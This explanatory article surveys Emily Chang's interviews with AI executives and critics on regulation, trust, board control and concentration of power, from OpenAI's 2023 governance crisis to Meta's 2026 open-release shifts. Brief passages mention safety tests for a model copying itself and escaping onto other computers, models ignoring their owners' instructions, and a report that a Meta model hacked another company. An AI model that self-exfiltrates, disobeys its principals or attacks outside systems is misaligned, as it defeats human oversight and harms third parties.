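# Emily Chang's questions to AI executives on regulation and concentration of power

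## The interviews and the three questions that recur

Emily Chang is a Bloomberg journalist who interviews the heads of technology companies. Since 2023 she has asked the people who run and fund the leading AI companies who should regulate them, who controls them, and why anyone should trust what they say about safety. She joined Bloomberg in 2010 after reporting for CNN from Beijing and London (Bloomberg Media, *Emily Chang*). She anchored the daily programme Bloomberg Technology for twelve years (Bloomberg Philanthropies, *Emily Chang*) and wrote *Brotopia* (2018), a bestseller about gender inequality in Silicon Valley. She now hosts and produces The Circuit, a series of long interviews, often filmed at the guest's office or home. Its podcast began in June 2023, just over six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

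On regulation, Chang asks whether government should oversee AI labs and which body should do it. In The Circuit's *Inside OpenAI, the Architect of ChatGPT* (2023), she asked Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, whether she would support a federal agency that vets AI as the FDA vets drugs. Murati answered that a trusted authority able to audit AI systems against agreed principles "would be very helpful". That is much less than the FDA's power to keep a drug off the market, and Murati did not say whether the authority could block a release.

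Another recurring question is who can overrule a lab's chief executive, and how much control over AI ends up with a few labs and the companies that supply them with money or computing. Chang remarked to Reid Hoffman, the LinkedIn co-founder and an early investor in OpenAI, that an elite group seemed to be developing much of AI. Hoffman agreed that in an ideal world the billions of people affected would help build it, but said that no technology in history had come about that way. He proposed a broader conversation about people's concerns, which would not change who has control.

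The question about trust concerns self-regulation, in which a company sets, applies and checks its own safety rules and no outside body can compel it. Chang asked Hoffman how the public could trust OpenAI, Microsoft, Google "or anyone to do the right thing". He pointed to the companies' safety and ethics staff and said they needed to be more transparent. Six days later Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, answered the question about himself with "You shouldn't", according to Fast Company Middle East's *Sam Altman*. That answer implies that someone else has to do the checking, which makes it relevant to regulation as well as trust.

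### The interviews

The dates and lengths of the podcasts up to 2025 come from My Podcast Data's episode index, *Explorez tous les épisodes du podcast The Circuit with Emily Chang*. The 2026 entries follow Bloomberg Originals' *Inside Anthropic, the $965 Billion AI Juggernaut* (2026) and *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026). One conversation, with Altman in June 2023, took place on stage at a conference and was not an episode of The Circuit; its date comes from Robison (2023).

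| Date | Guests | Form |
|---|---|---|
| 16 June 2023 | Mira Murati (OpenAI); Reid Hoffman | Podcast, 55 minutes |
| 22 June 2023 | Sam Altman (OpenAI) | On stage, Bloomberg Technology Summit |
| 18 August 2023 | Satya Nadella, chief executive of Microsoft; Altman | Podcast, 29 minutes |
| 9 May 2024 | Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google | Podcast, 40 minutes |
| 23 July 2024 | Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive of Meta | Podcast, 57 minutes |
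| 21 May 2025 | Altman, at the Stargate data-centre site in Abilene, Texas | Podcast, 31 minutes |
| 6 June 2025 | Nadella, with his predecessors Bill Gates and Steve Ballmer | Podcast, 54 minutes |
| 27 June 2025 | Marc Benioff, chief executive of Salesforce | Podcast, 31 minutes |
| 10 June 2026 | Dario and Daniela Amodei, co-founders of Anthropic | Edited episode, 47 minutes |
| 17 June 2026 | Dario Amodei | Extended interview, 70 minutes |

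### The critics' case

Everyone in the table works for, founded or has invested in a company that sells AI. Chang gave the opposing side an hour in Bloomberg's *Whistleblowers Warn About the Dark Side of AI*, released on 28 July 2023. She met her three guests at the Santa Fe farm of one of them, Ifeoma Ozoma, a former public policy manager at Pinterest. The others were Timnit Gebru, a former AI ethics researcher at Google who now runs the Distributed AI Research Institute, and Safiya Noble, a UCLA professor whose book *Algorithms of Oppression* argues that search engines reinforce racism.

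Chang told them that their concerns sounded like things Hoffman, Altman, Nadella, Pichai and Elon Musk all say they care about, and asked where the two groups diverged. Noble replied with the core argument against self-regulation, that the companies had taken over their critics' language and then "put themselves in charge of solving the very problems" the critics had raised. When Google announced an ethical AI team, she wondered whether somebody was playing a joke on her. In her account, looking responsible becomes profitable once customers start to worry.

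Ozoma and Gebru offered their own careers as evidence that employees can't restrain a company with mixed motives from the inside. Ozoma had persuaded Pinterest to stop promoting former slave plantations as wedding venues. She said that more than fifty articles praised the company for it, and that her manager then gave her a negative review for being biased. Gebru lost her job at Google in a dispute over a paper on large language models (she says Google fired her, while Google says she resigned). She said that Microsoft, Google and Twitch had since laid off ethics staff, and that most of the insiders she had been in contact with seemed to be losing their jobs.

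Two careers can't show that all internal safety work fails, and both women were telling their own side. Chang read out statements from Pinterest and Google at the end, but neither company addressed the details. Nadella did address the layoffs in The Circuit's *Microsoft & OpenAI CEOs* (2023), saying that safety and ethics had become part of core product design at Microsoft, so a separate team no longer made sense. It is hard for outsiders to judge whether that change strengthens the work or dissolves it, and critics object to this difficulty.

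Ozoma and Noble's argument about incentives depends less on personal testimony. Ozoma said that company lawyers have more say than chief executives over what a company will risk, and that they worry less about harm to workers or consumers than about harm to shareholders. Noble called the fines trivial and thought few people would want to be chief executive if the job carried personal liability. They also did not expect customers to discipline the companies by leaving. Ozoma said that a person can stop using a chatbot but cannot opt out of a police face-recognition database, or of an algorithm that helps decide who gets a mortgage or how kidney disease is treated.

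Gebru connected this to concentration of power. She expected AI companies to aim for one model that does everything, with everybody else building on top of "one or two or three companies". She also worried about the timing of regulation, and compared AI with the car. People once protested in the streets when cars killed pedestrians, but then cities changed around the car until the deaths seemed normal. Rules introduced after such a change can do much less.

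Chang asked whether regulation was the only way to keep the industry in check. Ozoma called it the most important way, because it reaches the most people and puts every company under the same framework. She had helped pass California's Silenced No More Act, which limits the use of non-disclosure agreements to keep employees quiet. Noble wanted companies to be liable for harm and injured people to have a way to seek redress. But Ozoma also described policymakers as "bought and paid for" by the companies they are supposed to regulate, with donations split evenly between the parties. If the companies have captured the legislature, new laws may restrain them no better than voluntary promises, and the critics had no full answer to this problem.

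They also meant something different by regulation than Altman did. According to Fast Company Middle East, he wanted certification for future models above a high capability threshold and lighter rules for small startups. Gebru wanted rules for systems already in use. In March 2023, an open letter asked for a six-month pause in AI development. She called it "completely unhinged" because it focused on a magical future technology while ordinary algorithms were causing people to lose loans and medical care.

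Twice the conversation turned to Chang's own interviews. Workers in Kenya had reportedly earned less than two dollars an hour making ChatGPT's output less toxic, and Chang repeated Murati's explanation that OpenAI had picked the contractor for its safety standards and had since stopped using it. Gebru replied that hiring a contractor is a known way to avoid being held accountable. Chang called it a fair point when Ozoma later said that journalists share the blame, since nearly every outlet rushes to cover a new product with talking points from the company's press staff.

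### How far to trust the record

Some of the interviews were published weeks after they were recorded, so a publication date can mislead readers about what a guest knew at the time. Chang says in the August 2023 podcast that she recorded Altman backstage at the June summit, eight weeks earlier. Nadella's half was probably recorded even earlier, in the spring, because Chang asks him about the collapse of three banks and he describes material from the launch of GPT-4 that had reached him the night before. Dario Amodei's interview was published about six weeks after filming, which a photo caption in Egypt Independent dates to 30 April 2026.

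Editing also changes the record. The Murati and Hoffman podcast runs for 55 minutes and the video for 24, according to Bloomberg Originals' listing, *Bên trong OpenAI, Kiến trúc sư của ChatGPT* (2023). GoTranscript's *Inside OpenAI*, a transcript of the shorter version, lacks the answer in which Hoffman opposed regulating straight away. In that transcript, Hoffman also speaks against slowing down just before Chang asks Murati whether OpenAI intends to do so. In the podcast, the two conversations are separate, and Murati's comes first.

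The Amodei interview exists as an edited episode and a longer extended interview, and the two contain different material. In the edited episode, Chang asks whether Anthropic can really build responsible AI while building "the most powerful technology in the world", and the next line in the transcript is another question. Anyone quoting the exchange from that version might think Amodei had dodged the question, but an editor had probably just moved it forward. The material was cut again for television, where a listing for Bloomberg's *Anthropic Co-Founders Dario And Daniela Amodei (Part 1)* (2026) gives it half an hour.

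Software produced most of the transcripts, and their worst feature is the speaker labels. The transcript of the critics' episode divides four women among nine numbered speakers. GoTranscript merges some of Chang's questions with the answers of Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, so Murati appears to ask whether humans really want AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that can learn and reason as well as people). The podcast transcript shows that Chang asked this. GrokVerse's *Meet the Mind Behind ChatGPT* (2025), a re-upload of the same video, attributes Chang's joke about the office's "Westworld spa vibes" to Murati and carries a date nearly two years too late, when Murati was running a different company.

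Comparing two transcripts reveals many of these errors. Murati's remark about an auditing authority appears in almost the same words in both, so its wording is fairly reliable. Where only one transcript exists, a short quotation is safer than a long one, and the sense of an exchange is a better guide to who is speaking than the speaker labels.

Several Bloomberg journalists have questioned Altman, so crediting the interviewer also needs care. Bloomberg's *Altman Says We Still Don’t Know How Much Energy AI Will Need* (2024) shows Brad Stone interviewing him at Davos in January 2024. Josh Tyrangiel conducted the Businessweek interview that Bloomberg (2025) discussed in a January 2025 podcast. Fast Company's account of the 2023 summit does not name the interviewer, but the description of Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman on the Future of AI (2023)* (2023) identifies her as Chang.

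### The rules at the time of each answer

US policy changed several times over these three years, so an executive who welcomed regulation in 2023 was welcoming something different from one who welcomed it in 2026.

When Murati, Hoffman and Altman spoke to Chang in the first half of 2023, the federal government had not yet agreed on any safeguards with the labs. The first came on 21 July, and the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* lists the seven companies that signed up: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. AP's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements* (2023) reported that the commitments were meant to ensure products were safe before release, and that some called for third-party oversight. They were promises with no statute behind them. The critics' episode came out a week later, and nobody in it mentions the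 commitments. This is probably another effect of early taping, since Gebru treats Musk's plan for a "TruthGPT", which he announced in April, as fresh news.

President Biden went further on 30 October 2023 with Executive Order 14110. Its provisions included having developers share information about the safety of their models with the government, according to The Conference Board. Pichai and Zuckerberg gave their 2024 interviews while the order was in force. *House Document 119-28* (White House, 2025) records that President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. When Chang's three podcasts came out in May and June 2025, no general federal law on AI safety had replaced it.

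California partly filled the gap on 29 September 2025, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the state's law on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models). It requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious safety incidents to the state, and it protects employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risks. Developers do not need the state's approval to release a model. The law took effect in January 2026, four months before Chang interviewed Dario Amodei.

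## 2023: who controls OpenAI, and why trust its chief executive

When Chang interviewed Altman on stage at the Bloomberg Technology Summit in San Francisco on 22 June 2023, she told him that he had an incredible amount of power and asked, "Why should we trust you?" (quoted in Analytics India Magazine's *Sam Altman Already Knew He was Going to Get Fired*). Altman answered, "You shouldn't", and gave two reasons why nobody had to. The board could fire him, and he had no super-voting shares, which carry extra votes and let a founder control a company while owning little of it. He added that people should not trust a single company with AI either, and that OpenAI's board should become more democratic over time, until it included all of humanity.

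This argument relies on trust in the structure around Altman rather than in Altman himself. It can reassure people who distrust him only if the directors know what he is doing, are willing to act against him, and can remove him without being forced to reverse the decision. OpenAI's structure mainly addressed their willingness to act. A nonprofit controlled the company, and its charter put a duty to humanity first. By November 2023 the board had six members, including Altman, and none held a financial stake (Jones, 2023, *After being blindsided by Sam Altman firing, Satya Nadella vows OpenAI governance*). Altman's original reason for going without equity was to keep a majority of the board independent of the company, as Robison (2023) reported from the summit in *Sam Altman says he doesn't need equity in $27 billion OpenAI*.

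The lack of super-voting shares matters less than it seems to, because such shares protect a founder where shareholders elect the board. OpenAI's investors did not elect its board, so Altman's answer depended on the directors. Someone who gives up equity can also have other motives for keeping a job. Robison quoted Altman's mentor Paul Graham, who had offered two explanations for why Altman would do work that didn't make him richer: he probably had enough money, and he liked power.

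Earlier that month, in Abu Dhabi, Altman had said he wanted to keep public shareholders out because OpenAI might one day have to make "a very strange decision" about superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), and he did not want Wall Street to sue him over it (Shin, 2023, *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public now*). He did not say what that decision might be. His reasoning is consistent with what he told Chang, since a nonprofit board is meant to put something else above profit. But keeping public shareholders out also means giving up their votes and lawsuits as checks on the chief executive, so even more depends on the board.

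### Microsoft's money and computing

Chang spoke to Altman again backstage at the summit, and The Circuit released that conversation in August. She asked how much control Microsoft had, and said she had heard people predict that it would buy OpenAI and make big tech bigger. In Chang's *Microsoft & OpenAI CEOs* (2023), Altman replied that the company was not for sale and that he didn't know how to be clearer. He said it was rare for a big partnership between tech companies to work well, and that this one did.

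That answer rules out a takeover, but Chang had also asked about control, and a company can have a lot of influence over a business it doesn't own. Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. Much of that would go back to Microsoft to pay for the cloud computing OpenAI used to train and run its models, according to the Miami Herald's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says AI is 'most important step yet'*. OpenAI therefore depended on Microsoft for both funding and computing.

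Chang also asked whether startups still had room, given that OpenAI was almost an incumbent already. Altman said people had once asked the same about OpenAI, when Google and its AI lab DeepMind seemed to have won. His reply is fair but limited, because OpenAI caught up with one technology giant by taking billions from another. Its success doesn't show that a newcomer can compete without such backing.

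Chang raised the same question with Nadella in his half of the episode, probably recorded that spring. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later left, had complained that it was now closed-source and effectively controlled by Microsoft, and Chang asked Nadella to respond. He said that OpenAI cared deeply about its mission, that openness has to be traded against safety, and that this was one reason OpenAI had set up its governance as it had. He added that Microsoft had its own principles and would stick to them. He did not say whether Microsoft controlled OpenAI, what rights its investment gave it, or what would happen if the two companies' principles conflicted.

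Reid Hoffman had answered Musk's charge more directly in the June podcast. He told The Circuit that the nonprofit controlled the commercial part of OpenAI "in every way that really matters", and that the commercial part existed to bring in capital for the mission. Chang asked whether moving from nonprofit to for-profit had been a bait and switch, and he said not at all. On the closed source code, he said OpenAI had held back its image generator, DALL-E, for four months of safety training. He said it then gave people access without publishing the code, so that staff could watch for abuse such as sexual images of children. Monitoring for abuse is a good reason to keep a model closed, but it doesn't address how much Microsoft could influence the company.

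Hoffman sat on Microsoft's board, had resigned from OpenAI's over the appearance of a conflict of interest, and said he had helped Nadella and Altman understand each other. He knew the arrangement well but was hardly a neutral judge of whether the two companies were too close.

Chang also pressed Nadella on the reported layoff of Microsoft's ethics team, and on a campaign group's description of the AI race as a "race to recklessness". He said safety was now part of core product design, welcomed scrutiny, and said no company can run ahead of the norms a democratic society enforces. (The United States had few such norms for AI at the time.) He asked why people worried about chatbots when they already accepted recommendation algorithms that nobody understood. The comparison is reasonable, but it doesn't answer the practical worry about the layoff, which is who could now delay a Microsoft product.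 A separate team can object to a launch from outside the product group, but safety staff within the group may report to the person who wants to launch.

### Audits, licences and lobbying

Backstage at the summit, Chang asked Altman about the "kill switch" that people said he had for AI. He said it was a joke. When she asked whether he could actually turn the technology off, he said OpenAI could shut down its data centres, but that the real kill switch was a set of practices: safety tests, external audits, and red teams, which attack a system to find its flaws. Finding a dangerous flaw early is probably more useful than cutting the power later, but Altman was describing self-regulation, even with outsiders involved. An audit restrains a company only if a bad result can stop a release, and OpenAI would choose the auditors and decide what to do about their findings.

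Five weeks earlier, Altman had asked Congress for a system with that power. At a Senate hearing on 16 May 2023, Senator John Kennedy invited the witnesses to name two or three reforms they would make. Altman's answer, in the hearing record published by Hendrix (2023), in *Transcript*, had three parts:

- A new agency would license any AI effort above a certain level of capability, and could take the licence away.
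- A model would have to pass specific safety tests before release, such as whether it could copy itself and escape onto other computers.
- Independent experts, from neither the company nor the agency, would audit whether the model met the standards.

Senator Lindsey Graham asked whether the threat of being put out of business would give companies an incentive to behave. Altman agreed that an agency should clearly have that power.

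Mira Murati and Hoffman wanted much less when their podcast came out a month later. Murati's auditing authority would have checked systems after developers had trained them, and she didn't mention a licence. She told Chang that human extinction was "certainly a risk" if AI systems came to set their own goals and had no use for people. But she wanted to work first on present problems such as made-up answers, because developers who couldn't handle those while the stakes were low would have little hope later.

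Chang asked Murati whether OpenAI intended to slow down, given the open letter calling for a six-month pause. Murati agreed with the letter that acceleration was a significant risk, but said a letter couldn't settle something so complex. She asked who would abide by it, and whether every country would. She wanted companies and governments to coordinate instead of blocking progress. She didn't say yes or no, though her answer implied that OpenAI would carry on.

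Hoffman opposed any regulation at that point. He said that to most people regulation means having to get approval before doing something, and he blamed this for slow innovation in regulated industries. Starting now, he said, would be "broadly dangerous and destructive". He proposed that government tell the companies its concerns and have them report their progress every month, perhaps on a dashboard that showed how they measured racial bias. If they did badly, talk of regulation could follow. His position makes sense given his view of the risks, because he thought a robot apocalypse extremely unlikely and worried more about delaying AI tutors and doctors for people who have no tutor or doctor. However, the dashboard would show the companies' own measurements, and nobody would have the power to check them.

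Altman's licensing proposal was the strictest of these, but it would have applied only to future systems, so GPT-4, which OpenAI was already selling, would probably have needed no licence. He told Senator Mazie Hirono that the scheme was meant for models approaching artificial general intelligence, not for current capabilities. When Senator Jon Ossoff asked where to draw the line, Altman said that the amount of computing used in training would be the easiest measure, but that he preferred a test of capabilities, such as whether a model could manipulate people's beliefs or help create new biological agents. At the summit, he again placed the threshold far above any existing model.

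Some critics suspected regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. Altman called this charge "intellectually dishonest" at the summit, according to Fast Company Middle East, because he wanted to spare small startups and open-source projects. He had also told the Senate that regulatory pressure should fall on OpenAI and Google. His reply is strong where today's small companies are concerned, but a startup would reach the threshold just as it became a serious rival to OpenAI, and would then face costs that OpenAI could more easily afford. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University who testified beside Altman, warned that heavy rules can keep out small players while achieving little else.

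The senators also raised concentration of power. Senator Cory Booker said he found it terrifying how few companies affected so many lives, and mentioned Microsoft's backing of OpenAI. Altman expected only a few companies to be able to build the most advanced models. He saw danger in this but also a benefit, since there would be fewer companies to watch. That benefit depends on a regulator able to watch them. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, said that Congress could create ten new agencies, but that the companies would "run circles around" them unless the agencies had money and scientific expertise.

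OpenAI had been less welcoming to regulation in Europe. Two days before the summit, Time published an investigation by Perrigo (2023), *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, based on documents from the European Commission. While the EU was drafting its AI Act in 2022, OpenAI argued that general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 should not count as "high risk", a label that brought legal duties of transparency, traceability and human oversight. In a seven-page paper that September, it described its safeguards and said it was concerned that the proposed wording would cover all its general-purpose systems by default. It also asked lawmakers to drop an amendment covering AI-generated text and images that people might mistake for human work.

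The version the European Parliament approved in June 2023 left out that amendment and put fewer duties on the makers of powerful general models. "They got what they asked for," said Sarah Chander of the campaign group European Digital Rights. It's hard to tell how much of this was OpenAI's doing, because Microsoft and Google had lobbied in the same direction. Daniel Leufer of Access Now, another campaign group, summed up the paper as "trust us to self-regulate". He complained that OpenAI boasted about its safety measures but refused when lawmakers proposed making them a legal minimum. OpenAI replied that European policymakers had asked for its comments, and that the draft had changed substantially since then.

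Altman's testimony doesn't strictly contradict the lobbying. OpenAI wrote the paper before it released ChatGPT, and a company can consistently want tough rules for future models and light ones for those already in use. But the European rules would have imposed costs on OpenAI's existing products, while the American licence would have cost it nothing for some time, so the lobbying is better evidence than the testimony of how much regulation the company was ready to accept. Congress never created the agency. Fortune (2025) reported that by May 2025 Altman was telling senators he wanted regulation that "does not slow us down".

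### The board fires Altman

With no licensing agency, the board was the main check Altman could point to, and it acted less than five months after the summit. On Friday 17 November 2023 the directors fired him, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them and that this had made it harder for them to do their job. They told Nadella about a minute before the public announcement, according to *OpenAI's 'unusual' board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission* (Confino, 2023). Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and the board's chair, did not know about the meeting beforehand. The other directors also removed him from the board, and he quit the company.

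Helen Toner, one of the directors, gave her account the following May. She said that after she co-published a paper comparing OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with Anthropic's, Altman lied to other directors to try to push her off the board. By then the board was already seriously discussing whether to fire him. OpenAI did not respond when Fortune (2024) asked for comment. Toner also said that he had given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. This is one side of a bitter dispute, but if she is right, the directors could not properly check the kind of practices that Altman had told Chang were the real kill switch.

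By Sunday investors were pushing for Altman's return (Mollman, 2023, *OpenAI investors are pushing for Sam Altman's return*). Microsoft then hired him to lead a new AI lab and offered to match the pay of any staff who followed him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 750 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned and reinstated him. Murati, whom the board had briefly made interim chief executive, signed first. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a director, also signed and publicly said he regretted his part in the firing.

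Chang interviewed Nadella on Monday 20 November, while all this was still going on. She asked whether he would seek a seat on OpenAI's board for himself or another Microsoft executive. He didn't commit to one, but said Microsoft would "definitely want some governance changes". He told her that "surprises are bad" and objected to changes being made without keeping Microsoft informed. In the spring he had used OpenAI's governance to defend the company against Musk's charge, but he wanted that governance changed after the board used its independence against Microsoft's wishes.

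Jones also reported that Nadella said he knew of no specific conduct behind the firing, only the "breakdown in communications" the board had cited. So Microsoft backed Altman without knowing whether the directors had a good reason to remove him. Nadella told Chang that Altman was working with Microsoft wherever he was, and that other OpenAI staff who wanted to leave would also be welcome. OpenAI still wasn't for sale, but Microsoft could now offer to hire its chief executive and nearly all of its staff. Microsoft could also have withheld the computing power OpenAI's models ran on, which Confino called an even bigger trump card.

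HITB's *Sam Altman's Second Coming Sparks New Fears of the AI Apocalypse* (Guest and Meaker, 2023) reports that by Tuesday night Altman was on his way back and most of the directors were gone. Guest and Meaker put Altman's summit remark to Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies existential risk. "It turns out that they couldn't fire him, and that was bad," Ord said.

At Davos in January 2024, Brad Stone of Bloomberg reminded Altman of his claim that the board could fire him. "The board did that," Altman answered. *Sam Altman admits being pushed out of OpenAI was 'wild'* (Pringle, 2024) reported that he said he was confused and caught off guard, but that this was the structure and the board had held all the power. He had started thinking about what to do next, and considered returning only when some of the directors called him the next morning. Anna Makanju, an OpenAI vice president, attributed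 his return to pressure from employees.

What Altman told Chang was literally true. The directors removed him without asking investors, and no shares or contract prevented it. But Chang had asked why people should trust him, and on that question Ord's reading is better. The power to dismiss a chief executive is reassuring only if the dismissal can last when he is popular and his backers are unhappy. Altman got his job back after about five days, and most of the directors lost their seats.

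The staff were not necessarily wrong to resist. Altman pointed out that resigning would have destroyed their equity, which for many was most of their wealth, and he took the letter as a sign of their commitment to the mission. But getting him back was also the surest way to protect that equity, so they may also have acted out of self-interest. OpenAI had taken care that its directors had no financial stake in the company, but the employees it depended on had a large one.

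The directors' handling of the dismissal may also have mattered. They explained little in public and did not win over investors or staff beforehand, and a board that had made a clearer case might have held out. One episode isn't enough to tell whether the board gave way because its design was weak or because it managed the dismissal badly. Altman told Fridman, in *Transcript for Sam Altman*, that his company "very nearly got destroyed" and needed a structure that could withstand much more pressure.

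At Davos he had also said that the board needed some accountability. That was reasonable, since the directors answered to nobody, but he did not say whom they should answer to. OpenAI had set up the nonprofit board so that it could overrule investors and employees, which would be harder if the directors answered to them.

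## 2024 and 2025: Google, Meta, Microsoft and the Stargate project

In May 2024 Chang reminded Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, that Altman had told her people shouldn't trust him, and asked why they should trust Google. Pichai agreed that nobody should trust it blindly. In the transcript of Bloomberg's *Google CEO Sundar Pichai and the Future of Search* (2024), he says that a society shouldn't deploy very powerful technology on a system of "trust people or trust companies". He expected regulation to play an important role as AI became more capable, but he wanted to leave room for innovation at this early stage because AI could do so much good in areas like healthcare.

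Pichai pointed to rules from outside the company, whereas Altman had pointed to his own company's board. Pichai did not name an agency or a level of capability at which the rules should start. He had taken the same position a year earlier, when he said on 60 Minutes that "over time, there has to be regulation", as Fortune (2023) reported.

When Chang asked whether people would one day laugh at today's models, Pichai said he hoped so, and that he saw no reason why computing wouldn't grow a hundred-thousandfold within a few years. If he was right, the early stage that justified light rules would end quickly, probably before most legislatures could agree on stricter ones.

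Chang also asked whether regulators should be looking at Microsoft's investments in OpenAI, Inflection and Mistral. Pichai described a vibrant, competitive field in which companies stay ahead by innovating, and did not mention regulators. An inquiry might have hurt a rival, but Google backs Anthropic, so it had little reason to invite one. When Chang asked if Google had considered splitting itself up, he said its investment in AI for search let it compete with Amazon and Microsoft in cloud computing. That is a real benefit of size, but it also shows how hard it is for a company without a search business to pay for the same research.

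Pichai rejected the idea that he was too cautious in the AI race and said technology companies have to move fast. He promised to work towards AGI in a "bold and responsible way". Chang cited a recent example of speed going wrong, in which Gemini, Google's AI model, had generated pictures of Asian Nazis and Black founding fathers. Pichai explained that Google had tried to make generic images, such as pictures of doctors, represent users around the world, and had applied the adjustment where it made no sense. Google was retraining the image model and spending more on testing, a case of self-regulation in which the stakes were low and the correction came only after the public had seen the mistake.

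Employees are another possible check on a company, and Google had just fired some of them for protesting against its cloud contract with the Israeli government. Pichai told Chang that Google fired them for their conduct rather than their cause, and that it gave staff many ways to raise concerns. He said almost all the employees he had talked to agreed with the decision, though few who disagreed would have told the chief executive just after the firings.

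His most ambitious proposal was international cooperation on AI safety. He expected China to be at the forefront of AI and said countries would eventually need a framework for working together on safety, as they have to some extent with nuclear technology, though he admitted this sounded far-fetched. In a later television interview he emphasized competition, warning that more than 1,000 AI bills in state legislatures could create confusing rules and leave the United States behind China, according to Fox Business' *Google CEO calls for national AI regulation to compete with China*. He still supported regulation, but now specified that it should be national.

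### Zuckerberg's case for open release

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, instead proposed to counter concentration of power by giving the technology away. In July 2024 Meta released Llama 3.1, a family of models, the largest with 405 billion parameters. It published the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so that others could download, change and run the model themselves. Zuckerberg wrote in a letter quoted by LWN (2024) that open source would ensure that "power isn't concentrated in the hands of a small number of companies", to which a reader replied that this was funny coming from him.

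Chang asked Zuckerberg how much of Meta's plan to share its AI was "a strategic way to control or own the next technology wave". In *Zuckaissance*, Coconote's transcript of the edited episode, Zuckerberg is open about the commercial motive. He said Meta had spent more than a decade building apps for phones that its competitors controlled, and he found it "soul crushing" when Apple told him he couldn't ship something. He wanted more control over the next set of platforms, and thought that sharing Meta's AI would help make it an industry standard.

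A selfish motive doesn't make the argument wrong. Once a company has downloaded the weights, Meta can't switch the model off or raise its price, so the company depends on Meta much less than it would on a lab that sells access. Open release does much less to spread the ability to build models, because a company still needs the money and computing power to train one of that size. Meta also decides whether to release the next one.

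Publishing a model's weights also creates safety risks, because the developer can no longer watch for abuse, which was Hoffman's reason for keeping OpenAI's image generator closed, or recall the model if it turns out to be dangerous.

Zuckerberg told Chang that he expected millions or billions of different models, and that building one superintelligence felt to him like "people trying to create a God". When she said that people had blamed him and Facebook for many things and asked why they should trust him with AI, he called it a loaded question. He said that not all the criticism had been fair but scrutiny was generally healthy, and that open source lets anyone examine the work. Outsiders can test an open model in ways they can't test a closed one, but much of the criticism of Facebook concerned how the company ran its services, and publishing a model's weights doesn't let outsiders inspect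 those decisions.

Chang also asked Zuckerberg whether the US Surgeon General, who partly blamed social media for poor mental health among teenagers, was right to call for a warning label on it. Zuckerberg said that the science had not proven a connection, and that Meta wanted to give parents controls. This is a useful comparison for AI because a public official had proposed a specific rule for Meta's existing products and Zuckerberg disputed the evidence for it.

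The episode discussed AI policy mainly in relation to China. Zuckerberg thought it wrong to "lock it all down" and doubted that the United States could stay five or ten years ahead. He considered a lead of six to eight months realistic, and said that leading companies should work with the government so that national defence got the best technology first.

### What Meta released later

A year later Zuckerberg was less sure about releasing everything. In July 2025 he wrote that Meta would need to be "careful about what we choose to open-source", citing the risks of superintelligence (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*). In April 2026 Meta announced a new model, Muse Spark, and kept it closed, according to TechCentral.ie.

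Zuckerberg returned to the 2024 argument in August 2026 with a 6,500-word essay, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, he argues, that person would win cases they deserved to lose, but if everybody had one, courts would be fairer than they are now. He applies the same reasoning to hacking, arguing that widely available AI would help people repair every system, and concludes that safety comes from a balance of power.

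The lawyer example works because each side in a lawsuit can answer the other. It works less well where attack is easier than defence, since an attacker may need only one flaw while a defender has to fix them all. Zuckerberg replies that defenders will have more computing power and sometimes better models. He is less confident about biological weapons, where he says there are few precedents for judging how likely the danger is.

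Platformer objected that Mark Zuckerberg's essay treats AI safety as a question of who holds power, when it is also a question of whether anyone can control the systems. Wide distribution doesn't solve the problem of control, because a model that ignores its owner's instructions will do so however many people own it. The timing was also awkward because the essay appeared days after a Meta model had hacked another company, according to *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026).

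The essay goes further on the government's role than the 2024 episode did. Zuckerberg proposes that labs share their models with the government during training, so that officials can review them and repair critical systems early. This would give the government information but no power to stop a release. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reported that he opposed any policy that would slow American releases "even by a month".

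He also said that Meta's independent board would approve the safety criteria for releases and check whether models met them. If he meant the company's directors, they are in a weaker position than the OpenAI board that fired Altman in 2023. Zuckerberg controls Meta through super-voting shares, so he could vote out directors who blocked a release.

Meta's releases that autumn were more cautious than the essay. On 12 October it introduced its most capable models and offered access through its own service (Meta, *Muse Wonder*, 2026). Three days later it published the weights of an older, less advanced model with 816 billion parameters, under a licence that limits commercial use (Meta, *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date*, 2026). Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, gave security and performance as reasons for keeping the better model proprietary (Kitson, *Meta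 expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, 2026).

Meta's argument for openness stayed the same, but its practice changed. In 2024 it gave away its largest model, and by late 2026 it was giving away its second best. Security is a plausible reason for holding back the best model, and closed labs give the same reason. *Meta embraces open-source AI models again* (Nolan, 2026) suggests that Meta may also have returned to open release to regain momentum after its models fell behind those of OpenAI and Anthropic. If so, Meta has more reason to be open when it is behind, and might become less open if it caught up.

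### Stargate and OpenAI's new structure

For her next published interview with Altman, Chang went to Abilene, Texas, in May 2025. OpenAI and its partners were building a data centre there for Stargate, the $500 billion project that President Trump had announced the day after his inauguration. In *Inside OpenAI's Stargate Megafactory with Sam Altman*, she speaks to Altman and Masayoshi Son, who runs the Japanese investment group SoftBank, about why they had partnered with the cloud company Oracle. When OpenAI announced the project, it said SoftBank would be responsible for the finances and OpenAI for operations. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment fund, was also investing.

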